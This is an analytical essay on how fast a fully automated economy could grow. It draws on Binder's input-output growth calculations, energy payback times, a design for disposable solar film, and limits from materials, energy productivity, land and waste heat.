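A solar panel's energy payback time limits how fast the energy supply can grow, but panels also need factories, and factories need steel, trucks and machine tools. In the four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast all of these could grow together if robots and AI did all the work. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In the first part, output doubles in about a year even though technology doesn't improve in any other way.

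That result is a Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the mix of goods that best reproduces itself.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an automated economy makes only machines and energy, and nothing wears out. Each machine can work in a workshop or a power station. In a workshop, it makes *m* new machines a year. In a power station, it takes *P* years to generate the energy needed to make one new machine, so *P* is its energy payback time.

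If a fraction *f* of the machines are in power stations, they supply enough energy to build *f*/*P* new machines a year for every existing one. The workshops have the capacity to build *m*(1 − *f*). Growth is fastest when the two are equal, because otherwise some machines stand idle:

*g* = *f*/*P* = *m*(1 − *f*)

Solving for *g* gives

1/*g* = 1/*m* + *P*

If a workshop machine makes two machines a year and the payback time is half a year, then 1/*g* = 0.5 + 0.5, so *g* is 1. New machines immediately start making more machines, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months. Binder's rates are also continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling in one year, and explosive growth (30 percent a year) starts at 0.26.

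Free energy would raise the rate in this example from 1 to 2. After that, only faster workshops could raise it further.

### The American economy with 398 industries

The US government's input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other. Binder combined the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

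Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the goods that industries use up, *D* the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and *K* the stock of equipment and buildings they need. The calculation finds the highest growth rate *g* at which production covers the goods used up, the replacements, and the additions to the stock, and the mix of output that achieves it.

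Industries also have to buy robots and computing in place of workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour, produces about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of a data center. It replaces around 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second.

The next table gives the growth rate at three levels of capacity use. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

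| Assumption | Plants run as they do today | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

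Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which means it would double in 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. Data for 18 other industrial economies give similar rates, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

The cost of robots and computing affects growth more than Binder (2026) sometimes suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he writes that a tenfold increase in that cost would have no significant effect on growth. But in his own table, the increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 when plants are staffed around the clock, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

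The row for delays assumes that equipment takes a month on average to come into use, and buildings six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In the two-industry example, if every new machine waits *T* years before it starts work, the growth rate solves

*g* × e^(*gT*) = 1

A half-year construction delay lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.70 per year, and a three-year delay lowers it to 0.35. Even with a three-year delay, an economy can double in two years because it can start many projects at once.

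Consumption roughly halves the rate under common assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, but Binder expects much higher investment once robots can staff new factories.

### Running out of oil

Depletion of metal ores has little effect on the growth rate. Over the first several doublings, copper and nickel mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

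Oil is a bigger problem. By Binder's estimate, doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of the roughly 1,500 billion that remain. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

One reader replied that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder agreed that there were plenty of substitutes and said the estimate applied only to current production methods.

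The main alternative is to electrify. Assuming plants are staffed around the clock and costs are those expected for 2030, the rate falls from 0.79 with fossil fuels to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of batteries. The reader who had mentioned liquid fuel also objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder accepted this too, so 0.45 is probably too high for present technology.

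### Why energy slows growth more than its price suggests

Later in the series, Binder removed the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that firms need only because they employ people. With plants staffed around the clock and no construction delays, the maximum growth rate rises to 1.15 per year with today's energy mix. If electricity replaces fossil fuels and all of it comes from present-day solar panels, the rate is 0.48, and output doubles in about 17 months.

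He also calculated how long each industry takes to produce enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including what its suppliers use.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy mix | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
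| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time today, and electric power has by far the longest in the solar economy. Payback times in today's mix are short because each counts only an industry's own product. Building a power station also takes steel, machinery and fuel, so the industries that supply them have to expand too. As in the two-industry formula, the payback times of many industries add up, so the whole economy needs about ten months to produce as much as it already has.

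Energy can have a large effect on the maximum growth rate even if it takes a small share of spending today. In the two-industry example, suppose people still do most of the work, a machine costs $100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. The owner of a machine in a power station needs to earn $5 a year from it. Building a new machine takes the energy that the power station machine produces in half a year, which costs $2.50, or 2.5 percent of the new machine's price. It also takes half a year of a workshop machine's time, which costs another $2.50, and wages make up the other $95.

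Now robots replace the workers at almost no cost, and the economy grows at its maximum rate of 1, or 100 percent a year. Owners can earn that return by using their machines to make more machines, so nobody will supply energy for less. Half a year of energy now costs $50. Energy's cost share has risen from 2.5 to 50 percent, although the power stations and workshops have not changed.

Energy's cost share is again a good guide to the effect of small changes, provided it is the share in the fast-growing economy and not today's share, which reflects expensive labor and low interest rates. In the example, a 1 percent cut in the energy payback time raises the growth rate by about 0.5 percent.

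Binder's results allow a similar estimate for the American economy. If energy were free, the maximum rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5, because the industries that make machine tools and steel would then limit growth. By the two-industry formula, energy therefore accounts for about 23 percent of the time the economy needs to reproduce itself with today's energy mix, and about 68 percent with present-day solar panels.

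Those shares depend on production methods designed for expensive labor. Factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of metal, which would suit an economy where robots are cheap. Binder let each industry use American methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and estimated a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the first because many products have changed too much to compare and he didn't recalculate the effect of depletion.

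### Starting from today's economy

No country could immediately grow at these rates, because the fastest-growing economy would make a very different mix of goods than today's economies do. Machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of American output to 17 percent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and metals such as steel and aluminum from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Consumer goods and most services would shrink to a small part of the total.

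Binder modeled the change with a planner who invests as effectively as possible while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals can double within months because the country makes little of either relative to what rapid growth needs. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. With half of output invested and a six-month delay before new capital comes into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

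Even with full automation and a planner who makes no mistakes, the energy supply would grow about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent a year during the second, so growth wouldn't be explosive in the first four years. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most.

Chips could also cause delays. One reader of the series argued that semiconductor production might be the main obstacle, because it is very complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders could compensate for long lead times by starting more plants. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail, and that a chip shortage could be hidden in data that group chips with other products. Advanced chips need machines that very few companies can make, so a shortage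 could easily be missed in an industry average.

### How quickly could robots double?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated growth from the time a dollar of physical capital takes to produce another dollar of value. Assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, they put the doubling time for robots at about a year, close to Binder's figure.

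Davidson and Hadshar then asked how much the doubling time would shrink as manufacturers gained experience. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could power about 10^14, a billion times as many. They judged from past cost reductions that production would have to grow between tenfold and 100,000-fold for the doubling time to fall by a factor of ten. By the time the number of robots reached the Earth's limit, it would double in a few days on the cautious assumption (100,000-fold), a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest (tenfold). The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend an experience curve across a billionfold increase.

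Their calculation also assumes that people reinvest all output. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of the two noted that doubling would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80 percent of output.

A reader there objected that, by published estimates, solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself in weeks, however good its robots were. Another reader replied that duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in days on sunlight alone, so physics doesn't require the process to take a year. The first reader accepted this but expected the need for sturdy panels to set the limit, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless.

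### Solar panels that last a year

The last part of Binder's series tries to answer that objection with a design for less durable solar panels. Most of the material in today's panels is there to keep them working outdoors for decades. An economy that doubles every few weeks doesn't need panels to last that long, because the panels already installed soon make up only a tiny part of the total.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Machines unroll the film across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metal as they charge, and the metal rusts as they discharge. Aluminum lines carry the electricity 1,000 kilometers.

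Building all this takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average supply:

| Part | Energy to build, megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 |
| Batteries | 0.17 |

One watt delivers 0.086 megajoules a day, so the panels take about ten days to generate the energy used to build them and their power lines. They take four days if factories use the electricity on site, because the lines take more energy to build than the panels do. With 1,000-kilometer lines, the time can't fall below about three days, because the chemistry of making each material requires a minimum amount of energy.

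Those figures leave out the factories. In a slow economy, a factory spreads the energy that went into building it over decades of output. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and have made little, so each panel has to repay more of that energy. With *g* as the growth rate per day, Binder's estimates imply

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which doubles the energy supply in 13 days. Including the time to build the factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. The AI model Claude estimated the size and weight of 36 kinds of industrial plant for this calculation, and some of those estimates may be too optimistic. Even if the factories needed as much capital as today's, the energy supply could double in about a month.

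Even if the energy supply doubled that fast, other industries would limit growth to a rate of about 1.5 unless they improved too. Replacing today's solar panels with Binder's would raise the solar economy's maximum growth rate from 0.48 to about 1.4, enough to double it every six months. For the economy to double in weeks, the industries that make robots, chips and trucks would all have to speed up by a similar amount. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably speed up that much but is less sure about complex machinery.

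### Are the panels and batteries realistic?

Nobody has built this system. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency, and Binder assumes 25 percent for finished panels that spend a year outdoors. The proposed battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But even if everything failed after three months instead of a year, the system would still have returned about nine times the energy used to build it. Wind may be a more serious problem, because a storm could destroy a large area of thin film at once.

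The batteries hold about 12 hours of average supply, enough for the night but not for a week of cloud. Scaling up Binder's figures suggests that batteries for a week would lengthen the payback time from ten days to about five weeks. That is still far shorter than the six years a present-day renewable system with storage would need if its EROI were only 5.

Materials are a firmer limit. The table compares the materials in the system with known reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. People currently use energy at a rate of nearly 20 terawatts.

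| Material | Million tons for 100 terawatts | Million tons for 1,000 terawatts | Reserves, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Cesium and iodine reserves would run out at 60 to 70 terawatts, after fewer than two doublings of present energy use. Tin would run out at about 480 terawatts, after fewer than five doublings. If the energy supply doubled every month, it would reach the tin limit in less than half a year. Engineers could probably find a cesium-free design, and iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost. These figures cover only the material in the system at one time. The system lasts a year, so the economy would have to recycle nearly all its tin or mine the same amount again every year.

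New mines might open too slowly to help. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar noted that exploration and feasibility studies usually take over a decade, followed by about two years of planning and permits and nearly three of construction. Davidson and Hadshar's side asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much robots working day and night could speed it up. That may answer the objection for construction, and mining companies can open many mines at once. But they have to find the ore first, and an economy that doubles every month would use up known deposits long before a normal search for new ones finished.

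At 40 watts per square meter, the film would have to cover at least 450,000 square kilometers of land, about the area of Sweden, to supply 18 terawatts. To supply 480 terawatts, it would have to cover 12 million square kilometers, more than the area of Canada.

Landowners and governments would have to agree to that, and Binder's fastest estimates assume no time for permits. If everything in the two-industry economy waited five years for permits, as long as some American solar projects wait for a grid connection, its growth rate would fall from 1 to about 0.27 under the delay formula, barely above the threshold for explosive growth.

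### Is the maximum rate a forecast?

Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought the series showed that an industrial explosion was possible but covered very little about how likely it was. This is a fair criticism of the growth calculations, which assume full automation and show what the machines could do if their owners wanted the fastest possible growth.

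Binder argues separately that someone would want to expand industry quickly. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and soon have a much larger industrial base. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries with a maximum growth rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Competition like this could keep investment high, especially between military rivals. But governments compete today while investing far less than they could, and the argument doesn't establish which of the rates in Binder's tables they would choose.

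A reader of the series asked who would buy all the output, since people can only use so many cars. Others answered that states could spend any amount on an arms race or on remaking the world to suit an ideology. Ordinary demand would also last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings.

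Binder's rates also measure physical output, not GDP, because prices would change too much for a conversion to be meaningful. An economy could double its steel, machines and electricity every year while the value of what people consume grew much more slowly. But physical output is the right measure for energy, because the machines need the electricity whatever its price.

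## Could output outgrow energy use, and where are the physical limits?

Binder's growth rates are for steel, machines and electricity. GDP could grow faster than these if people learned to produce more value with each unit of energy. By definition,

output = energy use × output per unit of energy

so the growth rates satisfy

1 + *g*_Y = (1 + *g*_E) × (1 + *g*_P)

where *g*_P is the growth rate of output per unit of energy, or energy productivity. When the rates are small, output growth is roughly energy growth plus productivity growth. The identity can't show what causes growth, but it does show how much energy a forecast requires. If output grows by 30 percent a year and energy productivity by 2 percent, energy use has to grow by 27.5 percent.

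### How fast has energy productivity grown?

The longest convenient record comes from the Statistical Review of World Energy, a yearly collection of energy data now in its 75th edition. Since the first edition, world energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Output per unit of energy therefore rose about 2.3-fold, or 1.1 percent a year. Output grew about 3.6 percent a year, and energy use grew roughly two-thirds as fast.

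Energy use per unit of output has fallen somewhat faster recently. According to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of a 2026 report on the United Nations' energy goals, world GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year between 2010 and 2023 while energy supply grew by 1.4 percent. In 2025 GDP again grew by 3.1 percent, and energy demand grew by 1.3 percent (IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*).

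Some rich countries have done much better. The United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Japan and the United States all reduced their energy supply after 2010 while their economies grew. The last column of the table shows how fast energy use would have to grow in an economy growing by 30 percent a year.

| Place and period | Growth of energy productivity, per year | Energy growth needed for 30% output growth |
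|---|---|---|
| World, last 75 years | 1.1% | 28.6% |
| World, 1990–2010 | 1.3% | 28.3% |
| World, 2010–2023 | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| North America and Europe, 2010–2023 | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| Germany, 2010–2023 | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| United Kingdom, 2010–2023 | 4.2% | 24.8% |

Even if energy productivity grew at the British rate, an explosively growing economy would need to double its energy supply about every three years. The whole world would struggle to match the British rate, because a country can raise its energy productivity by importing steel instead of making it, and the world can't.

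Part of the improvement also comes from how statisticians count energy. They measure coal by its heat content but solar power by the electricity it delivers. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* puts fossil fuels at 86 percent of primary energy and estimates that roughly two-thirds of their energy is lost during combustion. Replacing them with sources that avoid these losses would raise energy productivity about 2.3-fold. This gain can happen only once, and it would allow about three years of 30 percent growth without an increase in energy use.

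Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, found that energy productivity in advanced economies has risen in nearly a straight line for 40 years, so it gains about the same amount each year and its percentage growth rate falls. Energy was mostly cheap during those decades and people had little reason to save more of it, so productivity may rise faster when they can't get more energy. In an economy where σ is 1 and energy supply is flat, energy productivity rises as fast as output does. The American response to the oil shocks is some evidence that efficiency improves faster when energy is scarce, though even then it improved by less than 4 percent a year.

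### Rebound effects

When people use energy more efficiently, activities that need it become cheaper, so people do more of them. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy savings lost this way. If new motors could cut a factory's electricity use by 10 percent, but the factory runs them longer and saves only 4 percent, the rebound is 60 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, energy use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox.

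The size of the rebound depends on σ. Suppose energy efficiency rises by 1 percent, the price of energy stays the same, and energy is a small part of costs. The work that energy does becomes about 1 percent cheaper, so people want about σ percent more of it at a given level of output. Energy use then falls by about 1 − σ percent instead of 1 percent, which makes the rebound about σ. If σ is 0.5, about half the savings disappear.

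*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) estimates a much larger rebound. It uses a statistical model in which the relationships between American energy use, economic activity and energy prices can change over time. About three years after an unexpected improvement in efficiency, the rebound had offset almost all of the energy savings. The largest rebounds, in the 1990s, more than offset the savings, so energy use rose. Earlier studies using similar methods found even larger rebounds.

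By the rule above, these results would require σ to be close to 1 within three years, which is hard to reconcile with the response to the oil shocks or with Germany's experience in 2022. The model may produce these results because it has no direct measure of efficiency. A mild winter also lowers energy use for a while, and could appear in the model as an efficiency gain that later vanished.

A large rebound makes it unlikely that efficiency alone will reduce energy use. It doesn't make growth less likely, because people use the saved energy to produce something. If energy were the main limit on an automated economy, other buyers would use every unit saved, so the rebound would be 100 percent and the whole efficiency gain would become extra output.

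### What could AI change?

AI could make it cheaper to design efficient equipment and to run existing equipment well. For example, in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) say that calculating the best routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. A ton of ship fuel contains about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the energy saved would be thousands of times the energy used. These figures are a rough illustration, and savings of this kind run out because a better computer can't shorten a route that is already the best one.

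AI could also shift spending towards digital services, which may need little energy per dollar of value. According to the estimates behind Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an AI worker draws about 0.44 kilowatts, or 3,900 kilowatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity takes about 30,000 megajoules of primary energy at the average efficiency of today's power stations. The world economy now produces about $8,000 of output with that much energy, so an AI worker that did $40,000 of work a year would produce about five times as much per unit of energy. But this leaves out cooling and the energy needed to make the chips, and each AI worker's output would become less valuable as the number of AI workers grew.

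A shift towards heavy industry would raise the energy used per unit of output. China's energy intensity fell by nearly 4 percent a year between 2010 and 2019 but by only 0.6 percent a year over the next five years. The IEA attributes the slowdown partly to bad weather and partly to growth that relied more on industry and exports. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery, construction and metals take a far larger share of output than they do in any country today, so its energy intensity could rise at first.

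Contucci and colleagues report that energy productivity in England and Wales fell from 21 cents of output per kilowatt-hour before industrialization to 11 cents in the early age of steam, and later recovered to about 13 cents. They argue that engineers built steam engines before anyone understood the physics, whereas electricity and microelectronics came after the science and caused no such fall. They think AI resembles steam because companies are expanding it without a good theory of how it works. Energy productivity might therefore fall for a time, unless concern about energy use delays AI until it becomes more efficient.

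The English record shows that energy productivity can fall, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Production was also moving from workshops to mills and ironworks that ran on cheap coal, which would have lowered energy productivity even if engineers had understood their engines perfectly.

Today's data centers also use too little energy to cause a fall of that size. They account for about 0.6 percent of the world's primary energy. If they used ten times as much and produced nothing of value with it, world energy productivity would fall by about 5 percent. A fall like England's would require the rest of the economy to change too. If energy productivity halved over ten years while output grew by 30 percent a year, energy use would have to grow by 39 percent a year.

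### Growth in value without growth in things

GDP measures value, not weight or energy. A better medicine can be worth ten times as much as an old one and take no more energy to make. Real GDP also rises when software improves, if statisticians adjust for the improvement.

To calculate real growth, statisticians roughly weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If information technology makes up 4 percent of the economy, as it has for decades, and grows by 40 percent a year, it adds 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth. To produce explosive growth of 30 percent a year by itself, it would have to grow by 750 percent a year. If digital services were half of all spending, growth of 60 percent a year would be enough.

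AI could greatly raise the digital share by doing work that people do now, such as accounting and medical diagnosis. But for growth to continue, people would have to keep spending half their income on these services even as prices fell. Otherwise, Baumol's cost disease would slow GDP growth towards that of slower-growing industries such as food, housing and travel. People would not want a thousand times as much accounting, so most of the added value would have to come from better or new services.

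Official figures may also miss some of the value. Erdil and Besiroglu note that statistical agencies are slow to include new products and leave out much of the benefit of free services such as Wikipedia. They think these errors are unlikely to be large enough to hide explosive growth.

The value of output could conceivably grow rapidly for a few years with little extra energy, but it is much harder to see how output could grow a thousandfold this way. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 26 years. If energy productivity rose by 1.7 percent a year over that period, it would increase by a factor of 1.6, and energy use would have to rise about 640-fold. If energy productivity rose by 10 percent a year, more than twice the British rate, energy use would still have to rise about 80-fold.

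### How much sunlight is there?

Erdil and Besiroglu compare 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reaching the Earth with 4 × 10^13 watts of human energy use, and conclude that energy use could grow by about three orders of magnitude. Both figures are wrong, and both errors understate how much energy use could grow.

NASA's fact sheet *The Balance of Power in the Earth-Sun System* (2015) also gives the sunlight figure, as an average of 342 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. The surface is about 510 trillion square meters, so the total should be 1.74 × 10^17 watts, four times the total in the fact sheet. The fact sheet's total seems to be the average multiplied by the area of the Earth's disk, which is a quarter of its surface area. The entry *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* in the BioNumbers reference database gives 1.75 × 10^17 watts.

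Human energy use is about half of Erdil and Besiroglu's figure. Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts it at just over 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 terawatts (1.9 × 10^13 watts). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's total as 655 exajoules, or 21 terawatts. At a round 20 terawatts, sunlight exceeds energy use about 8,700-fold rather than 1,100-fold. This eightfold correction allows only eight more years of growth at 30 percent a year, or three if the economy doubles every year.

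People can use only part of that sunlight. NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* reports that clouds, air and bright ground reflect 29 percent of it, the atmosphere absorbs 23 percent, and the surface absorbs 48 percent, or about 163 watts per square meter. Solar panels that turned a quarter of this into electricity would deliver about 41 watts per square meter. The table applies that figure to the 100 million square kilometers of land that Erdil and Besiroglu count as habitable. It assumes energy use grows as fast as output.

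| Energy flow | Terawatts | Multiple of present use | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 8,700 | 35 | 13 |
| Sunlight absorbed by the surface | 83,000 | 4,200 | 32 | 12 |
| Panels on all habitable land | 4,100 | 200 | 20 | 8 |
| Panels on a tenth of habitable land | 410 | 20 | 11 | 4 |

A thousandfold rise in energy use, which takes 10 years with annual doubling, would require about five times the power that solar panels on all habitable land could provide. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of fuel, which might double the effective supply, and people could also put panels at sea. But covering a tenth of habitable land would change the planet enormously, and an economy growing by 30 percent a year could need that much land within about a decade.

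### Waste heat

Nuclear power avoids the shortage of land. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, contains about 25 billion times the energy people use in a year. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space.

Today this heat is about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) describes its contribution to global warming as negligible compared with that of carbon emissions. A hundredfold rise in energy from nuclear or fossil sources would bring it to about 4 watts per square meter, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. (Fossil fuels would add their own carbon dioxide as well.)

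The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, and its average surface temperature is about 15°C, or 288 kelvin. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. If people add *H* watts per square meter, and the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect stay the same, the new temperature is

*T* = 288 × (1 + *H*/240)^(1/4)

A hundredfold rise in energy use would warm the surface by 1.2°C, and a thousandfold rise by 11°C. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) makes the same assumptions and finds that warming would reach 7°C at 1.2 × 10^16 watts, about 600 times present energy use. Real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapor and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists expect about 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so a hundredfold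 rise in nuclear energy might also cause about 3°C. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold rise would take less than 18 years.

Solar power usually adds little heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is nearly true over forest or ocean, but less so in a pale desert, where a dark panel absorbs light that the sand would have reflected. If each square meter receives 200 watts of sunlight, and the sand would reflect 30 percent of it but the panel reflects only 10 percent, then the panel adds 40 watts of heat while producing about 50 watts of electricity. Builders would need to consider the color of the ground before covering millions of square kilometers with panels.

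Companies could also move computing into orbit, so that its heat never reaches the Earth. In a vacuum, spacecraft can shed heat only by radiating it. At 27°C, a flat radiator that emits from both sides needs about one square kilometer for each gigawatt, ignoring the sunlight that falls on it. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present energy use. An economy that kept growing by 30 percent a year, with energy use growing as fast, would need all of it in about 117 years.

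### Do physical limits rule out explosive growth?

A limit on an economy's size is different from a limit on its growth rate. If energy use can rise at most 200-fold, it can still grow by 30 percent a year for about 20 years. But if solar panels and storage take six years to return the energy used to build them, an economy powered by them can't grow by 30 percent even in its first year, however much sunlight it has. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually stop growth, and ask whether they would stop it soon enough to prevent explosive growth.

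Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, waste heat will bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The arithmetic is roughly right, but the growth rate is an assumption, taken from the last five years of data-center growth and applied from the start to all the world's energy use. Data centers use so little energy today that, growing at 15 percent a year, they would need about 34 years to reach the world's present total. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons why AI's growth might slow, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data.

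They also chose a very high limit, the point at which the oceans boil. Waste heat would cause people serious trouble long before that, and at 15 percent growth from today's total, energy use would rise a hundredfold in about 31 years. If anything, their calculation supports the possibility of explosive growth, since it implies that energy use could grow a great deal before reaching a physical limit.

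Carsten Herrmann-Pillath's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes further and argues that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth from AI. It starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Real computers can't reach this minimum because they work quickly and far from equilibrium, and Herrmann-Pillath suspects that large language models are especially wasteful. He argues that AI can't solve this problem because probably no computer can find the most efficient design. He adds that efficiency gains would lead to more use, and that faster product cycles would consume more materials.

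Most of these points are reasonable, but together they don't establish his conclusion. Landauer's minimum at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 1.8 × 10^−13 joules per operation, so even if every operation erased 100 bits, the chip would use about 600,000 times the minimum. Practical computers may never close much of that gap, but engineers can improve a chip without finding the best possible design. The human brain also shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, less than a twentieth of the estimate for an AI worker.

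Explosive growth might not require better chips. The 410 terawatts from solar panels on a tenth of habitable land could run more than 900 billion AI workers at 0.44 kilowatts each, or about 260 for every human worker today. Factories and robots would need much of that power, so the actual number would be lower. Still, Herrmann-Pillath would have to show that thermodynamics stops growth well below this level, but he doesn't estimate the limit.

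Growth would probably slow before it reached any of these limits, because people would use the best land and the richest ores first. Suppose energy supply can grow at most 200-fold, and its growth rate starts at 30 percent a year and falls in proportion to the share of that limit already reached. Supply would still grow by 28.5 percent a year after a tenfold increase, but by only 15 percent after a hundredfold increase. An economy could therefore grow explosively for well over a decade with little sign of the limit and then slow down within a few years.

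People could also choose to stop growth before it reaches physical limits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, and that the scale of the economy would overwhelm efficiency gains. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They question whether explosive growth is desirable and assume that it may be possible. Past improvements in energy efficiency support their claim about scale, since even Britain's rate of improvement would offset only about a sixth of 30 percent growth. The environmental damage would depend on the energy source, but even solar panels need land and mines.

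O'Neill and his co-authors propose legal caps on energy and material use, including limits on data centers. If all countries capped their energy use at today's level, output could grow only as fast as energy productivity, which rose 1.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2023.
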